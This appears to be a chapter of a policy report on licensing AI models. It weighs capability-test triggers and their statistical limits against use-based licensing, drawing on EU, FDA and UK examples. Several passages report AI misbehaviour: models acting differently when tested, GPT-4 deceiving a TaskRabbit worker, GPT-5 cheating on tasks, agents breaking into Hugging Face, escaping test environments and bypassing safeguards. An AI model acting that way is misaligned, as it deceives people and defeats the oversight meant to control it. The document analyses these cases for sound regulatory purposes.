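A capability trigger works only if test scores reflect what a model can do, whether the test is public or classified, like the NSA's. In 2023, even researchers who were open to licensing thought the tests were not good enough yet.

### Testing in 2023

According to Anderljung and colleagues, testing for dangerous capabilities at that time mostly meant naming an unwanted behavior and then improvising ways to make a model produce it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes some early examples. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examined GPT-4 before its wider release to see whether it could spread and sustain itself. In these tests, the team used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI and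 its testers checked whether GPT-4 could carry out cyber operations and buy certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was working on a game in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

Exercises like these can reveal a danger, but they don't produce a score that an agency could compare across companies. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that evaluations still needed to work the same way on every model and leave little to the tester's judgment. Tests also needed to be cheaper, safer to run and easier to automate, and to expose fewer trade secrets. Doing well on a test had to be strong evidence that a model had the dangerous capability. Someone with a legitimate mandate also had to settle the difficult trade-offs.

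Standardization and objectivity matter in a licensing test because companies with equally capable models should get the same result. A strong link between the test and real danger matters more, because a uniform test can still measure the wrong thing.

Shevlane and colleagues proposed using tests of dangerous capabilities in regulation. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused them or that the model itself applied them harmfully. Their examples of extreme harm included tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They thought that in a mature system, a risky training run could need approval from an auditor or regulator. Yet they called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that too much faith in test results could lead companies to release risky models.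 A model may, for example, behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

One success proves that a model can do something, but a model may fail only because the tester asked in the wrong way. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. An official who tested the model at release would have underestimated what it could do.

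Ordinary users also have trouble drawing out a model's full capabilities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little training worked on computer-based biology problems, with or without access to several leading AI models. Those with AI did better on 7 of 8 benchmarks and beat experts on three of the four that had expert scores. But the models often scored higher still without them, so the novices were evidently not getting the models' best performance.

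A test of the model alone would therefore overstate what these novices could achieve with it, while a test with novices would understate what a skilled user could achieve. Both tests are reasonable because they measure different things.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's score. *AlienBench* (2026) tests how far models depart from familiar animals when they invent alien creatures, on a scale from 0 to 10. Rewording the prompt changed a model's score by a median of 1.21 points. This is a test of creativity, and a test of a dangerous capability such as hacking might vary less. But if it varied as much, a model could score 5.5 with one prompt and 6.7 with another, so whether it crossed a license threshold of 6 would depend on the wording. *AlienBench* recommends using the same wording every time. This makes comparisons between models fair, but the chosen wording may still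 fail to show the most that any of them can do.

Giving models tools creates a similar conflict between testing every model the same way and drawing out the most each can do. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks and choose a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterward, software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating, and the staff check whether the model had enough room to finish its work. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

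METR adapts the scaffold to the model, which brings its results closer to the model's real ability but requires more judgment by the tester. Using the same scaffold for every model would make the procedure more standardized, but some models would do worse than they could. A regulator would have to make the same choice, and a company just below or above the threshold could argue that the tester had chosen badly.

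### Leaked questions and tests that run out

Developers train models on text from the internet, where many test questions also appear. Suppose a model can solve half the problems on a 100-question test without having seen the answers, but it saw the answers to 20 of them in training. It gets those 20 right and half of the other 80, so it scores 60 instead of 50. If the licensing threshold is 55, the developer needs a license for an ability its model doesn't have.

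With a safety test, the error goes the other way, because a model that has trained on the questions may pass without being any safer in situations the questions don't cover. Shevlane and colleagues worried that this could happen by accident or because a company wanted to pass an audit, and compared the second case to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They recommended that developers and auditors keep some tests private.

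Public descriptions of a test can help developers train for it even when the tasks themselves are secret. *How to game the METR plot* says that METR's well-known chart of AI progress relied on only 14 tasks in one important range of difficulty, and that a public paper described the topics of the candidate tasks. Many were cybersecurity puzzles. A developer could commission similar problems and train a model on them. This wouldn't quite be cheating, because the model would really get better at such puzzles, but its score would be a worse guide to how it handles unfamiliar work.

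New tests also become outdated quickly. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) notes that leading models score above 90 percent on older benchmarks such as MMLU, which limits how well those benchmarks can measure the best models. The article introduces a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 8 percent in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

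When a test is nearly saturated, its measurements of the most capable models become less certain. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR researcher Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required a license at 20 hours, METR could not have told Anthropic whether it needed one. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

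Measuring tasks by how long they take people adds further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, reanalyzes the data to allow for this. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. That is much less reassuring for a licensing agency, which needs to know where a particular model stands, than for forecasters, who need the trend.

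An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people, but equal increases in length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that required a new license whenever a model's horizon grew by a fixed multiple would treat very different advances as the same.

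### From a test score to help in the laboratory

A model can answer every test question about biological weapons correctly and still be of little help to a novice in a laboratory. This is a harder problem than the ones above, which concern whether a test measures ability correctly. The novice has to recognize the right materials, keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong, and much of that skill comes from practice.

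*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that tested this directly. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so participants could ask the models questions that might be blocked for a normal user.

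The participants had five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus used as a safer stand-in. Together, the tasks represented the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. More people in the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But in the DNA task the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and both groups named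 YouTube as their most helpful resource.

So few people finished that the trial could hardly detect anything but a very large effect, so it does not show that the models were harmless. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range still included no effect.

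Suppose a law required a license for any model that doubled novices' success at such work. The experiment neither proved a doubling nor ruled one out, because 2 lies inside the interval. These models would therefore need a license if the developer had to rule out a doubling, but not if the government had to prove one. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

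The trial also shows why it is risky to substitute a written exam for a laboratory test. On computer-based problems, novices with AI outperformed other novices and often experts. In the laboratory, a similar advantage had almost disappeared by the final result. The two studies used different people and tasks, so they can't show how much laboratory success to expect from a given exam score. But they suggest that an agency relying on exams alone would have flagged models whose practical help was modest at most.

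Another difficulty is choosing a baseline, since a regulator cares about the risk a model adds to what people could already do. Hong and colleagues used the internet as their baseline. By late 2026, a person denied the newest model could use an older one instead, possibly one with open weights.

In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of active work to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot on AI research and involved nothing dangerous, but the same design could measure how much a new model adds to an attacker's existing options.

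A license tied to the increase over the previous model can miss gradual gains. If five models in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20 percent over the one before, together they multiply it by about 2.5, but none of them would need a license if the threshold were a doubling. Comparing every model with a fixed starting point avoids this problem, but then a developer may need a license for a model that adds almost nothing to what its rivals already sell.

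### What thirty failures prove

Suppose testers give a model 30 independent chances to carry out a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The model could therefore still succeed almost 10 percent of the time, which is often enough for a user who keeps trying. When every trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the success rate, so it takes about 300 failures to show that the rate is below 1 percent and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

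METR (2026) gives a similar number in a January 2026 note on the limits of its time horizons. Testers would need about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task length to find out which tasks a model completes 99 percent of the time. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the instructions, a perfect model would score 98 percent, and its measured horizon at 99 percent reliability would be zero.

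The calculation also requires independent trials, but repeated runs of the same task often aren't independent. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The 30 failures might have come from six runs on each of five tasks. If a model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the repeat runs add no information, and the testers effectively have only five trials. The success rate on similar tasks could then plausibly be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent. A report of "no successes in 30 attempts" could describe 30 independent trials or effectively only five. A regulator would need to know how many different tasks the testers used and whether these resemble what an attacker would attempt.

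Evaluators may be able to run a computer task 3,000 times, but they cannot run that many laboratory trials with people. A test that finds no danger is therefore the weakest evidence of safety for dangers that must be tested with human participants.

### When most models are harmless

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous models are rare. Suppose companies submit 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. The test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. On average, the results look like this:

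| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Cleared | 1 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

About 70 percent of the flagged models (9.5 out of 13.5) are harmless, and one dangerous model passes. A stricter cutoff would catch more of the dangerous models but also flag more harmless ones.

Whether the test is accurate enough for licensing depends on what happens to a flagged model. If the developer has to do two more weeks of testing, catching four dangerous models seems worth nine or ten unnecessary delays. But if the agency refuses licenses based on the test alone, most of its refusals will be mistakes.

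Testing the flagged models a second time reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, only about one harmless model is flagged both times, so false alarms fall from 70 to 23 percent of flagged models. The second test also clears about one of the four dangerous models that the first one caught. It is doubtful that the errors would be independent, because two teams that ask the same badly worded questions will make the same mistakes.

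Testing fewer harmless models also reduces the share of false alarms, which is an argument for Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a first filter. If a filter left 20 models, including all 5 dangerous ones, the test would wrongly flag only 1.5 on average, and 27 percent of its alarms would be false. But any dangerous model below the compute threshold would go untested.

In practice, an agency wouldn't know whether a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models. To measure that rate, it needs models that it already knows to be dangerous. If it had five and the test caught four, the true rate could be anywhere from 28 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Medical researchers can check a new test for a disease against thousands of patients with a confirmed diagnosis, but nobody has thousands of models that have demonstrably helped to make a weapon.

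### What has changed by 2026

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues described the system of outside testers as underdeveloped. Since then the United Kingdom has created an AI Security Institute, the United States a testing center within its National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the European Union an AI Office. METR works with the British institute, belongs to the American center's consortium and gives the European office technical assistance. It has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A government that wanted to license models in 2026 could therefore call on experienced testers, which was hardly possible in 2023.

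Testers also get better access. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR evaluated the model and received the company's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. According to the *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) from METR, these answers made METR more confident in its measurements. An AI system that read GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating, which ordinary scoring might have counted as successes.

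The methods are more standardized and objective than the red-teaming of 2023. METR runs a common set of tasks on different companies' models, compares the results with those of paid experts, and publishes confidence intervals. Researchers can also run a randomized trial with 153 people, which is a much better guide to real danger than a list of alarming answers. But most of this progress is in measuring skills whose results a computer can check, such as programming.

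Models have improved even faster. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Tasks of this length are expensive to test. If METR wanted 300 varied tasks that each take an expert 27 hours, one human attempt at each would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work. At the reported pace, horizons would double more than three times in one year. Splitting the work among experts would save time but not money, and the testers would still have to invent the tasks and check that they work.

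Skills that depend on judgment are even harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of such skills. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A regulator can learn something from these results about the limits of current models, but they also show that scoring a task with no single right answer depends on the tester's own judgment, which Anderljung and colleagues wanted to reduce. METR reports elsewhere that AI agents perform substantially worse when graders assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

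Averages can also hide how reliable a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks, because the researchers built them from ones that at least one model had already got wrong. The paper reports that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently, on repeated tries and on closely related versions of a question.

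How a licensing agency should score a model's test results depends on the danger. A hacker who can easily retry needs only one success, so the score should reflect the model's best result over many attempts. In a long laboratory procedure, one wrong instruction can ruin weeks of work. A model that gets each of ten necessary steps right 97 percent of the time gets the whole sequence right only 74 percent of the time, if errors are independent. An agency that used one scoring rule for both would overestimate one danger or underestimate the other.

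Researchers have made less progress in linking scores to real harm. Hong and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report 2026 among other sources, write that too little research has examined whether strong scores on biology benchmarks mean that a model helps people in a real laboratory. Their own trial provides some evidence, but it used models from mid-2025. It ended in August 2025, and the results came out six months later, in February 2026. By METR's estimate of the pace in late 2026, time horizons would grow about threefold in six months, so a licensing agency that waited for such a trial would learn about models that the leading companies had already replaced.

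Some tests have also become more dangerous to run. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that a poorly managed test of whether a model could spread by itself might end with the model spreading. OpenAI's agents caused a different accident of this kind when they broke into Hugging Face. A license that requires more testing of the most capable models would also require safer places to test them.

### How far the comparison with drugs and aircraft holds

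Other regulators also issue licenses without certainty, so doubts about measuring dangerous capabilities don't settle whether governments should license models. Gary Marcus pointed to the Food and Drug Administration in 2023, and Shevlane and colleagues note that drugs, food, cars and airliners all depend on tests of risk.

The same arithmetic applies to rare side effects of drugs. If none of the 3,000 patients in a new drug's trials has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 cases among 10 million users. Drug regulators accept this risk because they weigh it against the benefit to patients, watch for side effects after approval, and can have a drug withdrawn. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

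This is a good reply to the objection that a test must be perfect before a license can depend on it. It works best for harms that are frequent and limited, such as help with fraud or small break-ins, because officials could notice a rising number of cases and restrict the model. It works less well for an epidemic, which might itself be the first clear sign that the license was a mistake. It hardly works for models with open weights, because no one can recall the weights after release.

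A model can also change after approval in ways a pill can't, because users can give it tools or train it to do something else. Doctors may prescribe a pill for new purposes, but the pill itself stays the same. Patients in a drug trial are also reasonably similar to the people who will take the drug, and none of them is looking for the most harmful dose. People who test a model have to anticipate users who will look for the most harmful ways to use it, with methods that may not exist yet.

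The American aviation standard appears more exact. It limits failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely to one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). No one could demonstrate by flying that an aircraft meets this limit, because that would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year.

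Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and use those rates to calculate how often the whole system will fail. If two parts each fail independently about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The assumption of independence can be wrong, but other engineers can examine it. A language model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and there is no accepted way to calculate from its design how likely it is to help someone make a weapon.

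Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which set how much additional harm is acceptable, as in aviation. They consider risk thresholds better in principle. But estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide individual cases, so they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them. An AI license modeled on aviation would therefore have the same kind of rule without the risk calculations that support it in aviation.

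Access to the evidence also differs, although the law could change this. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company let METR see confidential material but then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kind of evidence was missing.

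Regulators can read drug companies' trade secrets without publishing them, so the redactions don't prove that a licensing agency couldn't do its job. But METR had access because Anthropic allowed it, whereas a drug company that withholds data can't expect approval. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and more legal power would not solve that.

Time may be the largest practical obstacle. METR's standard measurements fit into the 30 days of government access that Executive Order 14409 allows, but the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. An agency could demand longer trials, as drug regulators do, but the delay would be long compared with the few months between leading models, and an older model that was nearly as dangerous might remain on sale in the meantime.

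Anderljung and colleagues suggested that a developer could release a model under careful monitoring, with limits on who may receive its weights, if tests reveal no severe risk but leave considerable doubt. A regulator could lift the restrictions after perhaps 12 months without clear signs of danger. This approach borrows the most useful part of drug regulation, the ability to keep learning after approval. It requires the developer to keep control of the model during that time, which rules out open weights.

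## Uses and deployment settings as the trigger

A regulator that cannot reliably measure what a model might do could instead license particular uses of it. Under a use trigger, the license attaches to using a system for a named purpose, such as diagnosing patients, screening job applicants or recognizing faces, regardless of the underlying model. A hospital would need a license for a diagnostic program even if it ran on a small, old model, but nobody would need one to plan a vacation with the most capable model in the world.

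A release trigger applies to making a model widely available, regardless of how people use it. Gary Marcus described one at the Senate hearing of May 16, 2023. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he wanted a safety review before a company introduced anything to 100 million people, and an agency that could recall products afterward.

The choice of trigger affects how many applications an agency has to handle. If 5 companies released general models, 40 software firms built hiring tools on them, and 10,000 employers used the tools, a release license would require 5 decisions. A license for AI in hiring would require 40 if the software firms had to apply, or 10,000 if the employers did.

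### IBM, the British government and the two senators

Christina Montgomery of IBM testified beside Marcus and Altman and disagreed with both. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023) compares AI to a wrench. People can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for those products have little to do with the wrench. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", meaning rules for specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Congress would define the high-risk uses and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and assess high-risk systems for bias and other effects on the public. She gave police investigations and credit applications as examples of worrying uses.

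IBM wanted uses to trigger duties rather than a license requirement. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether companies should need a license to produce tools like ChatGPT, Montgomery answered "some of them, potentially, yes" and returned to the need to define risks. She also told him that the country didn't need a new agency. *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI*, a later IBM text in Inquirer Business, rejects AI licensing altogether as a blow to open innovation.

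Montgomery's follow-up answers, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023), add that existing agencies should enforce the rules, that private citizens should not be able to sue under them, and that the rules should target whoever deploys a system. IBM sells AI tools to other businesses, so many of those deployers would be its customers. That is a reason to examine its argument closely, though IBM also wanted developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data.

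The British government had reached a similar position in March 2023. Its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, does not assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies. For example, AI that looks for superficial scratches on machinery at a power plant is fairly harmless, although power plants are critical infrastructure. A chatbot that sorts customer requests for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot used in medical diagnosis. Existing regulators would apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields, at first without new legislation. The government expected that a new AI regulator would add confusion and come into conflict with existing regulators.

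Of the three plans, only the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, whose second category was models for high-risk situations, tied licensing to a use. It required the developer to hold the license. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, companies that deploy AI in such situations would separately have to tell people when AI was making a decision about them and let them ask for a human review. The framework doesn't explain what happens when a developer sells a general image model and a customer turns it into a face recognition system. The developer might then need a license because of the customer's decision.

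### The European list of high-risk uses

Montgomery told the senators that the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, was very consistent with precision regulation. The finished law has the most detailed list of uses anywhere. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, standalone high-risk systems include those used for hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification, access to education, border control and law enforcement. Another category covers AI inside products that already have their own safety laws.

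| Category | Examples | Who usually checks the system before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone high-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, border control | The company that provides it | December 2, 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products | Medical devices, toys, elevators | Depends on the product's own law | August 2, 2028 |

None of these duties applies yet. The law was due to cover the standalone uses from August 2026, but an amending regulation delayed this by 16 months. The regulation took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Dansk Standard's *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Naming a use in a statute evidently doesn't settle which products it covers, since the European Commission was still consulting in May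 2026 on how to tell which systems are high-risk, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

Once the duties apply, a company that sells a hiring tool will have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The company will then assess its own product against these requirements, sign a declaration that it conforms, and enter it in a public database. These duties will not amount to a general license, because no official has to approve the tool before the company sells it, although authorities can investigate later and order it off the market.

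The Act does contain one requirement that works like a license. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few serious purposes, and they need authorization from a judge or an independent authority for each use, with an exception for emergencies. The authorization attaches to a single operation, such as a search for a kidnapped child, so police may need a new one to use the same software the following week.

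### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long required permission for particular uses of software. Under federal law, a program can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Most low-risk devices need no review. A moderate-risk device usually needs clearance, for which the maker must show that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need approval, which requires stronger evidence. Devices that have no predecessor but are not especially dangerous can take a separate route.

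In 2018 the FDA used that separate route for IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It was the first device the agency authorized to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the image. The maker had tested it on 900 patients with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The program correctly identified 87.4 percent of the patients with more than mild damage and 89.5 percent of those without. The authorization covers only screening for diabetic eye damage, so the company couldn't market the same program as a test for glaucoma.

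Testing an AI system for a named medical purpose is much easier than making the measurements a capability trigger requires, because the purpose comes with a known population, a correct answer for each patient and an existing standard of care. The FDA only had to determine whether IDx-DR was good enough at one task, not everything it could do.

But the FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends, which the maker has considerable control over. A developer that sells a general assistant without claiming that it diagnoses anything can argue that the assistant is not a medical device, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. Doctors may also use an authorized device for purposes the FDA never reviewed. The Marcus proposal was modeled on the FDA but would have gone further than the FDA does, because it covered a general product with no stated medical purpose.

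### Does harm depend on the use?

The case for a use trigger relies on the claims that harm depends on context, that each sector's regulators know that context best, and that ordinary uses can remain unlicensed.

When the danger is a mistake, the risk depends on how a system is used. A face recognition program might wrongly match two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. If it protects a phone, a stranger who picks up the phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking it. If the police use it to compare a photograph with a database of 10 million faces, it will produce about 1,000 false matches, and an officer may arrest one of those people. A threshold on the program's error rate would treat both uses alike.

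Context matters less when a model offers help that is dangerous in the hands of almost anyone who wants it. Instructions that let a novice grow a dangerous virus are no safer in a homework app than in a laboratory tool. A single flaw in a model can also affect many uses. The British government gave the example of a biased model that hospitals and recruiters both build into their systems, which could lead to discrimination in medical care and hiring. A health regulator and an employment regulator would each have to find the flaw, although only the developer could correct it at the source.

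The claim about expertise is strongest where a regulator already tests products or supervises firms. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, still relied on it in May 2026, when he said that banking regulators had always meant to regulate the use of AI and had not treated it as a different technology, according to Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*. But a regulator can know its sector without knowing how a language model fails. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Chris Coons said that existing agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need. Montgomery agreed and proposed a procedure for finding the gaps.

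Britain looked for such gaps and found large ones. In February 2024, the government published its response to comments on the white paper, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It announced £10 million to help regulators prepare for AI, or about £700,000 each if shared equally among the 14 bodies it had asked for AI plans. The government still favored regulating the use of most AI systems, but it conceded that this approach "may miss significant risks" from highly capable general-purpose systems. These systems did not fit within any one regulator's remit, and many regulators struggled to enforce rules against the companies that trained them.

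To illustrate the problem, the response describes a fictional accounting firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from a British software company. The software company built the tool on a foreign developer's model trained on biased employment records. A rejected applicant sues for discrimination. The law will often hold the accounting firm responsible because it made the decision, but the firm knows the least about the model and can't repair it. A use license would create the same difficulty if the accounting firm had to apply for it.

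British policy has moved only slightly since then. The king's speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill, although Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models (IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*). In September a government spokesperson warned against assuming that the existing framework would always be enough (Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026)). In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). By December it had decided to seek an international agreement before any dedicated AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)).

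The strongest claim for licensing by use is that ordinary uses stay free of licensing. Neither someone who asks a chatbot for a restaurant recommendation nor a developer whose model did nothing on the list of licensed uses would ever deal with the licensing agency. Compute and capability triggers cannot ensure this, because they apply to a model before anyone knows what people will do with it. But how much stays free depends on the length of the list. Hiring, lending and education are ordinary activities too, and a license for AI in hiring could reach every small business that uses software to sort applications.

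### A general assistant with no fixed purpose

Altman's written testimony, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), describes how customers were using GPT-4 two months after its release. Khan Academy was testing it as a tutor, Morgan Stanley's financial advisers were searching the firm's documents with it, the payments company Stripe was using it to help detect fraud, and lawyers were drafting with it. He wrote that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its technology.

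A use trigger needs a rule for deciding what a general-purpose model is for. If the law relies on the developer's declared purpose, a line in the terms of service saying "not for medical advice" may be enough to avoid a license. Under a foreseeable-use test, every general assistant would need a license for every purpose on the list, because users will ask it about things like medical symptoms and loans. This would amount to requiring a license for release, but with much more paperwork.

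The law can also base duties on what customers do with a system. Under the AI Act, a business that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. This works well for a software firm that builds a hiring product, but badly for a bakery owner who pastes 40 job applications into a chatbot and asks for the best five. On a strict reading, she now has to document the risks of a model whose inner workings she has never seen. Authorities might well not read the law that way, but she can't be sure beforehand.

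Senator Mazie Hirono raised a related objection in 2023, when she told Montgomery that the same tool could write a joke or produce material for election fraud. She did not see how a system based on uses would distinguish the two. The difference may lie only in what the user does with the text afterward, which neither the developer nor a licensing agency can see.

### Criminals and open weights

A use license screens hospitals, banks and police forces, which are easy to find and have budgets and reputations to protect. People who use AI to commit fraud won't apply for one, so the requirement only adds another offense to those they are already committing.

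The company that runs a model has more influence over a criminal who uses it than a licensing agency does. Altman reported that GPT-4 refused more than 99 percent of requests for prohibited content, which still lets through up to 10,000 in every million. He also told the senators that OpenAI could notice a user generating misleading tweets in bulk, even if each tweet was acceptable on its own. A release license could require such safeguards from every developer, but a license for medical or hiring uses would not, because the developer whose model the criminal uses may have no customers in either field.

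Safeguards of this kind largely disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, compares the result to pirate radio in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). His agency issued more than three million licenses for the airwaves and still had to hunt for unlicensed stations, including a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expects freely available models to make "pirate AI" just as easy.

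If anything, the comparison is too optimistic. A pirate station has to broadcast to reach anyone, so inspectors can trace its signal with direction-finding equipment, whereas a model running on a private computer gives off no such signal.

For lawful institutions, though, a use trigger works better than the alternatives when model weights are open. A health regulator can find a hospital that diagnoses patients with a downloaded model as easily as one that buys the service from a large company, and can order it to stop. A release license has no effect once the weights are public.

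### Models that never leave the company

A use trigger would cover some uses inside an AI company. For example, a license for AI in hiring would apply to a developer that screened its own job applicants with an unreleased model. But developers mostly use their newest models to write code, run experiments and test other models, and no list of high-risk uses includes those activities.

Events in 2026 showed that this gap matters. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed or confirmed that models had entered real outside systems during tests, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In November, the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee summarized the year's incidents in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which describes agents that escaped from test environments, gained access to government systems and bypassed safeguards.

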